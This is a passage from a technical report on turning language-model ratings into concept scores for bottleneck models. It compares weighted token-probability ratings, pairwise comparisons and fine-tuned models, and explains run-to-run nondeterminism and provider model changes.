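Heaping does little harm if we only want to know which of two very different texts scores higher. But a bottleneck also depends on the distances between scores, because the prediction layer multiplies each score by a weight. If a model writes only 1 or 8, a nine-point concept becomes a yes/no concept, and reviews that describe moderately varied menus end up in one group or the other.

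### Three political datasets

Licht and colleagues looked for ways to get better scores than these, using three collections of English-language texts about US politics: 334 survey answers that express varying degrees of fear about immigration, 935 advertisements from the 2008 Senate elections, and 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, in which some speakers were seeking information and others were grandstanding.

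People had judged these texts by pairwise comparison, which means choosing the text that shows more of the concept from each pair. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into a score z for each text by assuming that

P(i beats j) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(zᵢ) + exp(zⱼ))

If one text's score is 1 higher than another's, it should win 73% of their comparisons. The software finds the scores that best fit all the choices, and those scores served as the reference.

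The language models then scored the texts by both methods. For ratings, Licht and colleagues took the weighted mean. For pairwise comparisons, they asked about each pair in four arrangements of order and labels, averaged the probabilities, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results. They also fine-tuned smaller models on the human comparisons. If r(x) is the fine-tuned model's score for text x, training minimizes

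loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). The loss is small when the text that people chose has a much higher score. After training, the model scores each text by itself, without further comparisons.

| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.84 (0.16) | 0.87 (0.19) | 0.56 (0.19) |
| Weighted rating, Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.87 (0.20) | 0.92 (0.17) | 0.66 (0.29) |
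| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.89 (0.19) | 0.73 (0.22) |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on all training pairs | 0.91 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.19) | 0.78 (0.16) |

*Rank correlation with the human reference scores, with the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 1 in brackets. The prompts for Qwen contained five scored examples.*

Weighted ratings ordered the texts better than pairwise comparisons on all three datasets, though the lead on immigration fear was about the size of the sampling error. Pairwise comparison had smaller errors on immigration fear and grandstanding, but it had an advantage there because its scores and the reference scores both came from a Bradley–Terry model, which tends to give them similarly shaped distributions. A prediction layer can also correct some of the error in the weighted ratings by stretching or shifting the whole set of scores.

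Weighting ratings by token probability can't undo heaping, the bunching of scores at a few values. On the advertisements, the weighted ratings of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B had similar correlations (0.90 and 0.92), but Llama's error was larger (0.25 versus 0.17). Llama's probabilities were so concentrated that its normalized scores still bunched around 0.0, 0.9 and 1.0 after weighting.

Licht and colleagues report that weighting tended to improve on the plain written rating for nearly all combinations of model and prompt on advertisements and grandstanding, and for most on immigration fear. They also found that pairwise comparisons were better than written ratings. Because they report the direction of the improvement from weighting but not its size, the study is stronger evidence that weighted ratings are better than pairwise comparisons than that they are better than written ratings.

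The human scores are also an imperfect standard. Experts' direct ratings of the advertisements correlated at 0.85 with the scores from human comparisons, lower than Qwen's 0.91. Licht and colleagues also picked out 60 pairs of survey answers that Qwen and the human scores ranked in opposite orders, most of them by a wide margin. Four people judged these pairs again without knowing which method had produced which order. A majority agreed with Qwen on 41 pairs and with the human scores on one. The rest were ties or had no majority. Two of the four judges had co-written the study, and agreement among the judges was modest, but at least some of Qwen's apparent errors were probably errors in the human scores.

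### What comparisons and fine-tuning cost

Five hundred reviews form 124,750 possible pairs for each concept. We could compare each review with only 20 others, but that still takes 5,000 pairs, or 20,000 calls with four arrangements per pair. Rating the same reviews takes 500 calls. A bottleneck also has to score new reviews, so using comparisons would mean keeping a set of old reviews to compare them with.

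The score then depends on that set. Chuang and colleagues scored each company by its expected rate of wins against 24 others, so the median company always gets about 50%, even if every company improves. Their pairwise scores separated the climate leaders from the rest about as well as weighted ratings did (overlap measures of 0.47 for pairwise scores and 0.44 for weighted ratings). The pairwise scores were much more evenly spread, which might suit a linear prediction layer, but 24 comparisons per company would be a lot of computation just to get rid of heaps.

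Scoring with a fine-tuned model takes little compute, but the fine-tuning needs human labels. DeBERTa, a small text model, ranked texts better than Qwen's weighted ratings on two of the three datasets after fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled pairs. Labelling that many pairs for each of thirty concepts would take 60,000 human comparisons, though the work may be reasonable for one or two concepts that contribute most to the explanation.

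### Direct comparisons with written ratings

Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, compared token-probability scores with written ones. Their judge models scored answers from language models in three ways: a written rating from 1 to 10, the probability-weighted mean over the same scale, and the probability of "yes" when asked whether the answer was good. In the table, Selene-1 is trained specifically for judging, and the other models are general-purpose.

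| Judge | Pairs: written | Pairs: weighted | Pairs: "yes" | Ratings: written | Ratings: weighted | Ratings: "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

*Pairs: how often the preferred answer of two got the higher score, averaged over ten benchmarks. Ratings: average correlation with ratings by people or GPT-4.*

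For the first three judges, weighting helped to choose between two answers but made no difference to the correlation with individual ratings. The gain on pairs comes largely from ties between written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues broke these ties at random in the main comparison, while the weighted mean usually broke them correctly. In a separate test, a Llama 70B judge's written ratings from 1 to 10 were higher for the preferred answer in 61% of pairs and tied in about 27%.

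Scoring concepts is closer to the rating tests than to the pair tests because each text gets its own score, which suggests only modest gains. However, the reference ratings in those tests came from five-point scales, which makes it hard for a finer score to show an advantage. Girrbach and colleagues also compared the judges' ordering of answers from 22 models to each prompt with a ranking by GPT-5 Mini. Llama's rank correlation with that ranking rose from 0.30 with written ratings to 0.45 with weighted ones.

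Weighting failed badly for Qwen3 14B. In the ranking test, its weighted scores had a correlation of −0.15, compared with 0.40 for its written ratings. Girrbach and colleagues attribute such failures to poorly calibrated probabilities. Another possible cause is that Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so the best rating, 10, starts with the same token as the worst, 1. If the software read only the first token, it would have given the best answers some of the lowest scores, which would fit a negative correlation. Whatever the cause, comparing the weighted scores with the model's written ratings would have quickly revealed the problem.

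Girrbach and colleagues, and Gulati and Wunder, also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict the score from the model's internal activations instead of its output. A probe brought Qwen3 14B up to 78% on pairs. Probes need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, and they may not carry over to new material. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe for Llama 3.1 on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on a harder set, it ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 60% of the time, compared with 86% for a probe trained on the harder set. Some other settings also differed between the two sets, so the change of problems may not explain the whole drop.

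### Using the whole distribution

A weighted mean discards information too. The mean is 3 whether a model gives 100% probability to a 3 or splits it equally between a 1 and a 5. We can avoid this loss by passing all the probabilities to the next stage.

In *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, answered nine questions about a conversation between a user and a technical support assistant. Eight concerned properties such as naturalness, conciseness and citation quality, and the ninth asked how satisfied the user would be. Most had answers from 1 to 4. A small neural network used the probability of every possible answer to every question to predict how a particular human judge would answer.

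The first layer of the network computes σ((W + Wₐ)[1; x]), where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, W holds weights shared by all judges and Wₐ holds adjustments for judge a. A second layer works in the same way. The output is a probability for each answer judge a might give, and the prediction is the mean of that distribution. Hashemi and colleagues left the input probabilities unnormalized so that the network could learn to discount a question when much of the probability lay outside the permitted answers. With their prompts, the probabilities of the permitted answers nearly always summed to almost 1.

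| Prediction of user satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 1.19 | 0.11 |
| Weighted mean | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| Network with the satisfaction question only | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| Network with all nine questions | 0.42 | 0.35 |

*Root mean square error on the 1-to-4 scale and correlation with the human judges' answers, for 223 real conversations.*

Taking the weighted mean instead of the top answer reduced the error by about a quarter but hardly improved the correlation. A mean avoids extreme values, which reduces large errors even if it adds no new information. Both methods had a larger error than the 0.82 from predicting the average human score for every conversation. Asking the other eight questions and training on human answers improved the results much more than changing the read-out did.

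Hashemi and colleagues designed something close to a concept bottleneck, since the network's only input is the answers to named questions, not the conversation itself. But one of those questions is about the outcome itself, and a network with two hidden layers has no single weight that shows how much conciseness counted. A linear layer could take the same input and would have readable weights. With five possible ratings, each concept would need four weights instead of one, because the fifth probability follows from the others. Thirty concepts would need 120 weights, which is a lot to estimate from a few hundred training texts.

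### Written probabilities

A model can also state probabilities in its reply. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3 32B for the probability of each category of a text, such as "factual", "opinion" or "mixed" for a news sentence. Probabilities stated this way are a kind of written rating, so any service can supply them. Wang and Li compared the full set of probabilities with a single label, the most probable category from the same reply.

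In one dataset, five people labelled each sentence. Among sentences that a model labelled factual, those with a higher stated probability generally had more human votes for "factual". The same was true of sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but not of those labelled mixed. The stated probabilities therefore contained some information about human judgment that the single label did not.

Wang and Li used the models' output as the outcome in regressions, for instance to estimate how the share of opinion differs between left-wing and centrist outlets. Without correction, probabilities gave more accurate estimates than single labels in five of nine comparisons, hardly better than chance. After correction with a sample of human labels, probabilities did better in all nine. In a bottleneck, the concept scores are the regression's inputs rather than its outcome, so the result may not carry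 over.

### Extra information about the label

In a bottleneck model, the extra detail in a graded score can improve predictions but make the explanation misleading. For example, two reviews might both complain about a limited menu, one from an otherwise delighted customer and one from a furious customer. A model might write 2 for both, while the probability-weighted means are 2.4 and 2.1 because each review's tone shifts the probabilities. Tone also predicts the number of stars, so the prediction layer can use this difference to predict better. The explanation will then attribute an effect of the customer's mood to menu variety.

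Researchers usually call this leakage, meaning that a concept score gives the prediction layer information about the label that isn't part of the concept. Written ratings can leak too, but a coarse score can carry less of this extra information. If switching to weighted scores improves the star predictions, we should check whether it also brings the menu scores closer to human menu scores. If only the star predictions improve, that suggests leakage. The comparisons by Licht and colleagues and by Girrbach and colleagues don't help here, because neither study used the scores to predict a separate label.

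### Probability and degree

The probability of "yes" reflects the model's confidence that a text shows a concept, not how strongly the text shows it. Calling someone "a bit of an idiot" is clearly an insult, but a mild one. A model asked whether that comment is insulting could give 97% to "yes". It might give only 50% for a comment with a phrase that is either an in-joke or a vicious slur, because the model can't distinguish the two. Ranking the comments by these probabilities would place the mild insult far above the possible slur.

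The bottleneck for hate speech by Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues uses this probability as the score for each adjective. That is sensible if the prediction depends on whether the adjective applies at all, but if it depends on how strongly the adjective applies, we should ask about degree. The results from Girrbach and colleagues fit this distinction. The yes probabilities did reasonably well at picking the better of two answers, but they correlated less well with graded ratings than the weighted mean did for three of the four judges in the table, and most were close to 0 or 1.

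A rating scale asks about degree, but its weighted mean still mixes degree with uncertainty. If the model gives the ambiguous comment 50% for a 1 and 50% for a 5, the mean is 3, which describes neither reading. The standard deviation of the ratings separates this case from a comment that is moderately insulting beyond doubt:

spread = √( Σᵣ (r − mean)² · P(r) / Σᵣ P(r) )

The spread is 2 for the ambiguous comment, 0 for a 3 given with certainty, and 0.85 for the review in the worked example. Storing the spread next to the mean takes no extra effort and shows which scores a person should check.

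The same confusion arises with answers in words. The Text Bottleneck Model maps answers to −1, 0 and +1, so a weighted score would be P(wide variety) − P(low variety), divided by the total probability of the three answers. With the probabilities used earlier, 5% for "wide variety", 25% for "uncertain" and 70% for "low variety", the score is −0.65. This reflects only how the model divided its probability between the three answers, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the menu is somewhat limited, which was not one of the options.

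The mean also assumes that the steps of the scale are equal. Hashemi and colleagues note that their method treats a prediction of 1.4 for a true 1 as being as bad as a prediction of 2.6 for a true 3. A probability of 70% doesn't mean that the answer is right 70% of the time, or that 70% of people would give it. Licht and colleagues found that, on the same texts, the models' confidence varied widely with model size and prompt setup.

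### Which services provide token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open model can read every token probability. Commercial services decide which probabilities to return, and their support has been inconsistent. They usually call the feature "logprobs", short for log probabilities.

Google announced support for token probabilities in its Gemini models on Vertex AI in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). J_Kvt later reported on Google's developer forum that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash did not (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*). Another user reports that one of Google's newer programming interfaces has no setting for them (*Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*).

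According to a reply in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI's reasoning models, including GPT-5, have never returned token probabilities. In a later thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user switched reasoning off and got the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.4, but the same request to GPT-5.4 mini failed.

These forum posts are users' reports, not official documentation, and any of them may be out of date by the next release. The safest check is to send one request to the exact model that will do the scoring, with the same settings. If the provider later withdraws token probabilities, a bottleneck's prediction layer that was trained on weighted means would have to work with written ratings.

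A limit of 20 tokens seems to have little effect on the scores. When Licht and colleagues used GPT-4o, at least one of the nine ratings was missing from the 20 most probable tokens for more than 90% of texts. But a missing rating can't be more probable than the last token on the list. If that token has a probability of 0.0001, and the listed ratings account for nearly all the rest, a missing rating could move the mean on a 1-to-9 scale by no more than about 0.0008. GPT-4o's scores ranked the advertisements as well as the best open model's scores did. Gulati and Wunder simulated a limit of 20 for their yes/no scores and found practically no effect.

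### The case for written ratings

Written ratings work with any service, even when the provider changes what it returns. The model can reason as much as it needs to before giving a rating, which may matter more than fine gradations when a text is long or a concept is complicated. Written ratings also allow answers such as "not applicable" without further arithmetic. We can average several runs if we need a graded score.

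Written ratings are also easy to audit. If a record contains a review, the passages the model extracted and the answer "low variety", anyone can check whether the answer follows from the passages. A score of 2.35 computed from token probabilities doesn't match any description on the scale, and no passage in the review supports 2.35 over 2.58. People who have to justify decisions in medicine or lending may prefer a written rating because others can agree or disagree with it.

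For a model that answers directly and provides its probabilities, the weighted mean is still the better default on a rating scale. It usually ranked texts or answers at least as well as the written rating in these comparisons, and it needs no extra calls. The exceptions, such as Qwen3 14B, are severe enough that we should always save both scores. If the two differ by more than about a point on many texts, the most likely cause is a fault in how the software reads the tokens.

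## Why can the same prompt give a different score on another run?

A score can change between runs because the software may pick the answer at random, and because rounding errors in the model's arithmetic can vary. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice but not the rounding differences. For a short answer, the random choice usually has a much larger effect than rounding. The evidence comes from exam questions, general text generation and software agents, not from complete bottleneck models.

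### One draw and ten draws

Suppose we ask whether a review describes a varied menu, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. At a temperature of 1, the score is 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the rest. The standard deviation of one draw is

√(p(1 − p)) = √(0.6 × 0.4) = 0.49

or about half the scale. Two runs disagree 48% of the time.

The standard error is the typical distance between the average of n independent draws and the true probability. It equals the standard deviation of a single draw divided by √n. For ten draws it is 0.49 / √10 = 0.15, so averages of 0.5 or 0.7 would be common when the true probability is 0.6. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 96 draws. Scoring 500 reviews on 30 concepts would then take 1.44 million calls, compared with 15,000 if the service returns the probability itself.

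A majority vote also needs many draws to settle a borderline case. If the probability of "yes" is 0.6, the majority of 11 answers will be "no" about a quarter of the time. Clear cases need far fewer draws. At a probability of 0.98, the standard error for ten draws is 0.04.

In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025), Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues at IBM measured how often models repeat their answers. They asked models the same four-option exam questions ten times at each of three temperatures, and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same letter at least nine times. If a model had a 0.6 probability of answering yes to a yes/no question, its answers would pass that test about 5% of the time.

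| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

*Questions that a model answered consistently.*

These models are old now, but the table shows that how often answers change between runs depends heavily on how a model spreads its probability across the options. The larger models put nearly all of it on one option for most questions, so their answers seldom changed even at a temperature of 1.

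Averages over a dataset hide most of this variation. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered only half the questions consistently at a temperature of 1, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy across the ten runs was 0.3 percentage points. Consistent answers can also be wrong. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer on 18% of the questions.

### When repeated draws estimate the token-probability score

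Over many runs, the share of "yes" answers approaches the probability of the "yes" token, and the average written rating approaches the mean of the possible ratings weighted by their probabilities, but only under certain conditions.

The temperature has to be 1 for repeated draws to estimate the model's own probabilities. At 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.6 for one of two possible answers becomes 0.69, and more draws would bring the estimate closer to 0.69 instead of 0.6.

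The software also has to draw from all the tokens. Many services offer top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and top-p is set to 0.5, "yes" is the only token kept, so every run returns "yes" and the estimate is 1 instead of 0.6.

If the model reasons before it answers, the token probability in each run depends on that run's reasoning, so the average over runs no longer estimates the probability from any single run. The average is usually more useful as a concept score.

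Repeated draws have to be independent. A service that stores a reply and returns it for an identical request will appear perfectly consistent. Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial services partly for this reason.

### What a seed fixes

Computers normally make random choices with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces random-looking numbers from a starting value called the seed. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains how software uses such a number to pick a token. The software divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per token, each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains the number. In the menu example, any number below 0.6 gives "yes". The same seed produces the same number and therefore the same answer.

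A fixed seed makes a run repeatable but doesn't make the score more precise. Ten runs with the same seed produce the same draw ten times, so their average still has the standard error of a single draw, 0.49.

A fixed seed can also correlate the errors of different reviews. If the software restarts the random number generator from the same seed for each review, all the reviews get the same random number. If that number is 0.55, reviews with a probability of "yes" above 0.55 score 1 and the rest score 0. The seed therefore sets an arbitrary cutoff for the whole dataset, and a different seed would change it.

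Even with a fixed seed, the answer can change if the probability changes slightly. If the random number is 0.600 and the probability of "yes" moves from 0.601 to 0.599, the answer becomes "no". Such tiny changes also affect answers at temperature zero.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Researchers documented differences between runs at temperature zero before they could explain them. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. GPT-4o gave the same answer all ten times to 99.6% of questions about following directions, but to only 50% of college mathematics questions. The differences disappeared when they ran a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual methods for speeding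 it up. They suspected that those methods caused the differences, but could not check this on the commercial services.

The underlying cause is that computers store a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1000 gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real computers keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and small differences carry through to the final probabilities.

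The software that computes a model's next token generally adds numbers in a fixed order, as long as it receives the same set of requests. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's cores finish their work is not the main reason the order of addition changes, though it is a common explanation. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

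But a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, because this is much faster, and the set of requests changes from run to run. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines their subtotals. In the example above, one core would add 1000, 4 and 4 in turn and get 1000. With two cores, one might hold the 1000 while the other adds the two 4s, giving a combined result of 1010.

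A review's score can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between users' requests. Software avoids this if it adds the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) also identifies varying batch sizes as the largest source of nondeterminism. LMSYS is the organization behind SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

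### A thousand answers at temperature zero

Thinking Machines Lab gave the model Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the researchers replaced the standard calculations with batch-invariant ones, whose results don't depend on how many requests are processed together, all 1,000 replies were the same.

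Both birthplaces are correct, but a single different token changed the text that followed, because the model chooses each token based on what it has already written. The length of a reply therefore matters for concept scores. A model that gives its rating first has only one token at which the rating can change. If it writes several hundred tokens of reasoning first, the text can diverge at any of them, although different reasoning may still lead to the same rating.

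*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and type of graphics processors can also change answers at temperature zero, and that reasoning models are especially vulnerable. A batch-invariant program may therefore still give different answers on different hardware.

### Borderline probabilities

Replies show only the rounding differences large enough to change a word. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined the probabilities directly. They gave exam questions, batched with other questions, to four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each set-up 50 times and recorded the probabilities of the ten most probable tokens at each step. They stopped comparing runs once the texts diverged, so the probabilities they compared always followed the same words.

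Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely varied between runs, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied considerably. The variation was similar in all four models and on four kinds of processor, and it increased with batch size. Over 50 runs, the highest and lowest values differed by less than 0.01% for about 90% of the probabilities, but the difference reached 5% for about 1% of them. Large differences were more common for borderline answers than these overall figures suggest, because most of the recorded probabilities were close to 0.

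The rounding differences shifted the model's raw scores for tokens by about the same amount everywhere. As with a change of wording, such a shift matters most for probabilities near 50%. For two possible answers, a small change Δz in the log odds changes the probability p by approximately

Δp ≈ p(1 − p) · Δz

A shift of 0.1 changes a probability of 0.6 by 0.024 and a probability of 0.98 by 0.002. The variation is fairly even for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 because the factor p(1 − p) stays between 0.16 and 0.25 in that range.

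For a borderline concept, the effect of a small shift in log odds depends on how we read the score. If "yes" has a probability of 0.51 and the log odds fall by 0.1, the probability drops to about 0.485. A token-probability score falls by only 0.025, but the written answer at temperature zero changes from "yes" to "no", so a score based on that answer drops from 1 to 0. At a probability of 0.6, the same shift doesn't change the written answer. The written answer is most likely to change for reviews where "yes" and "no" are nearly tied, a much narrower group than those with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

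Sampling accounts for nearly all the uncertainty in a one-token yes/no score, even if the probability of "yes" varies slightly between runs. If the average probability is 0.6, the standard deviation of a single draw is 0.49 whether the probability is exactly 0.6 every time or varies slightly around it. Fu and colleagues conclude that these variations can substantially affect text generated at temperatures above zero, but this overstates the problem for a one-token score.

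The tests used fairly small models on one processor at a time, so the amount of variation may differ in large commercial systems. The effect should still be greater for mid-range probabilities, because that follows from the formula.

### Cached prompts and compressed models

Scores can also differ when a server handles only one request at a time. Many servers store the calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins with the same words (prefix caching). In a bottleneck, the instructions and the concept question might be the same for all 500 reviews, so the server would process them only once. Reused and fresh calculations can add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the score.

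*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolated the effect of caching by sending requests one at a time, with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed. Repeated runs with caching off matched in every token and reported probability, but many replies generated with caching on differed from the uncached ones.

Caching had a larger effect on quantized models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. The main test used 80 software-agent tasks, averaging about ten requests each. For Qwen 2.5 7B, caching changed the course of 37.4% of the tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with four-bit weights. A single concept score would change much less often, because one changed word early in an agent's task affects everything the agent does later. A second test, with one mathematics problem per request, is closer to concept scoring.

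| Weights | Replies with different text | Answers that became right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 3.5% | 0 of 200 |
| 8-bit | 44.5% | 4 of 200 |
| 4-bit | 41.5% | 4 of 200 |
| 3-bit | 48.0% | 3 of 200 |

*Effect of caching on Qwen 2.5 7B's solutions to mathematics problems.*

Most of the changes affected only the text of the solution. In a longer test with the four-bit model, switching the cache on or off changed whether the answer was correct on 12 of 500 problems. The model answered 459 correctly with the cache on and 453 with it off. That difference could easily be chance, so neither setting was clearly more accurate.

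The agent tests also show that the risk of a different token depends on how close the top two tokens were. The table gives the results for the four-bit model. Its middle column converts the gap between those two tokens into probabilities, as if they were the only possible answers.

| Gap in log odds | Probabilities of the two answers | Tokens that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 50/50 to 52/48 | 19 of 42 |
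| 0.1 to 0.3 | 52/48 to 57/43 | 22 of 90 |
| 0.3 to 1 | 57/43 to 73/27 | 20 of 246 |
| 1 to 3 | 73/27 to 95/5 | 4 of 629 |
| Above 3 | More than 95/5 | 0 of 8,038 |

If concept answers behave like these tokens, the answer to a question with a 60/40 split would change about 8% of the time in this set-up. With 16-bit weights, it should change much less often, because caching typically moved the gap by 0.028 instead of 0.16.

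Quantization did not make near-ties much more common. The gap was below 0.1 for about 0.6% of tokens in both the 16-bit and the four-bit model. To separate the effect of the rounded weights from that of the calculations, the researchers converted the four-bit weights back to a 16-bit format, which kept their rounded values, and ran them with 16-bit arithmetic. The share of tasks that caching changed fell from 81.9% to 33.4%. Most of the increase therefore came from the special arithmetic that the program, llama.cpp, uses for quantized models. Other programs may behave differently.

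When the researchers restored the same stored calculations before each run, the cached replies matched exactly too. The server's answer depended on both the request and what it had processed earlier. Someone who scores a dataset twice may therefore get different results because the first run filled the cache. With llama.cpp's default settings, a second kind of cache changed the outcome of 31 of 80 tasks when the researchers repeated a run. With that cache off, the outcome changed for 1 task.

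### The cost of identical answers

Processing every request alone would remove the batch effects, but it would waste most of a processor's capacity. Batch-invariant calculations allow batching but are slower than standard ones. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version that the lab had made little effort to optimize.

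SGLang has adopted the same approach. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second, depending on the workload. The mode also slows down requests that don't need a repeatable answer. When only one of 11 requests running together needed one, the speed of the whole batch fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

The paper's own system, LLM-42, instead checks tokens after generating them. It generates a group of tokens with the fast standard calculations, then recalculates them in a group of fixed size so that the order of addition is always the same. If the two versions match, it keeps the tokens. Otherwise it goes back to the first difference, takes the token from the recalculation, and continues from there. Because only the requests that need repeatable answers go through this check, the batch of 11 reached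 911 tokens per second.

Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in all but one of the workloads. It regenerated at most 11% of the tokens. Gond and colleagues tested only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with replies of roughly 200 to 500 tokens. A one-token concept score might need even less extra computation, because LLM-42 computes the first token of a reply in a fixed way and has to check only the later ones.

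None of these methods makes a borderline score more accurate. If "yes" and "no" are almost tied, a deterministic server gives the same answer every time, but that answer depends on the order of addition its programmers chose.

### Which services offer a temperature or a seed

People who run an open model can usually set the temperature and the seed, and can control how the server batches requests. Commercial reasoning models offer much less control.

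Users can't set a temperature for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while reasoning is on, according to *gpt 6 astra*, a page from the makers of LiteLLM, a tool for calling many companies' models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists reasoning levels from "low" to "max" and none that turns reasoning off. A proposed code change on GitHub quotes OpenAI's documentation for the older GPT-5.4, which does allow a temperature and token probabilities, but only with reasoning set to "none".

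Anthropic's recent models have similar restrictions. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), the temperature must be 1.0 or unset for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*. Users also can't turn off Fable 5.1's reasoning.

Some services accept a temperature setting but ignore it. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service silently ignores temperature for Claude Sonnet 5. Old scoring software that asks for a temperature of zero would keep running without an error, but its scores would be random draws. Sending the same borderline review ten times should reveal this, because if "yes" has a probability of 0.6, all ten answers would match only about 0.6% of the time.

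According to the unofficial reference *openai chat completions*, OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 don't accept a seed. Hydari and Iqbal note that commercial services that do accept one may promise only their best effort at repeatable answers, because the equipment behind the service can change.

If a model fixes the temperature at 1 and doesn't provide token probabilities, the only way to get a graded score from a yes/no question is to call the model repeatedly. A temperature of 1 is right for this because the answers then follow the model's own probabilities, averaged over the reasoning it produces on different calls.

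## What happens to scores when a provider changes the model?

Concept scores can shift when a provider changes the model that produces them, even if the texts and the prompt stay the same. Providers replace, adjust and retire models on their own schedules, and users can see only some of these changes. The measurements in this section come from essay scoring, investment decisions and models that judge other models' output, not from complete bottleneck models.

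### Four kinds of change

Some model names refer to different models over time by design. OpenAI's chat-latest points to the newest model that ChatGPT offers its paying users. OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update to chat-latest on August 6, 2026, and OpenAI updated it again on October 7. Someone who scored reviews with chat-latest in July and again in November used two different models.

Researchers usually avoid model changes by choosing a snapshot, a dated version that the provider says it will not change. But a version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the model will stay the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) reports that Google released gemini-3.7-flash on August 13, 2026, and eight weeks later began sending requests for it to gemini-3.8-flash.

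A provider can also train a model further without changing its name, or keep the same weights and change how it serves them. Serving includes hardware, numerical precision, default settings and any hidden instructions the provider adds to the prompt. Users can't easily tell whether the weights or the serving changed.

| Change | Example | What users can see |
|---|---|---|
| Redirected name | gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash | A changelog entry, if the provider publishes one |
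| New weights under the same name | Further training of a model already in use | Usually nothing |
| New serving | Lower precision, or a new hidden instruction | Usually nothing, sometimes an incident report afterwards |
| Retirement | gpt-4-0613 | Advance notice, then failed requests |

Many services return a model name with each reply. The name may reveal that a request was redirected to another model, but it stays the same if only the weights or the serving setup changes.

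### Can anyone still repeat the original bottleneck?

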